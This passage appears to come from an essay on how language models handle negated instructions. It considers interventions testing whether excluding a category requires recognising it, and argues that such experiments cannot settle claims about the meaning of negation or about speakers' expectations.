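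Interventions could also test whether a model relies on recognising the excluded category. A model told not to write in French will often write in English, which doesn't require it to detect French. Suppose researchers disabled whatever allows a model to identify French text. If it then quoted French sentences despite the ban but still left out German when told to, it had probably been using its ability to recognise French. If it followed the ban as well as before, it was probably relying on a preference for English. Whether models answer by suppression or construction is a related question, although a model that constructs "not in Asia" from the prompt has still read "Asia".

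These results would apply to particular models and tasks. Whether exclusion requires recognizing the excluded category depends on the kind of exclusion. Cautious exclusion doesn't require it, as the example of the permitted list shows.

Such experiments cannot settle the claim about meaning. "Not French" means the same thing whether a person, a classifier or a language model reads it, and a model that ignored "French" would misinterpret the phrase without changing its meaning. Measurements could show how a model arrives at an interpretation, but whether that interpretation is correct depends on what the phrase means in English.

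They can't settle the expectation claim either, because it concerns speakers and their audiences. If researchers found that a model infers from "Do not mention the merger" that a merger is under discussion, they would know what the model has learned about how people use negation. To find out whether people deny only what somebody expected, they would need to study conversations and run experiments like Wason's.
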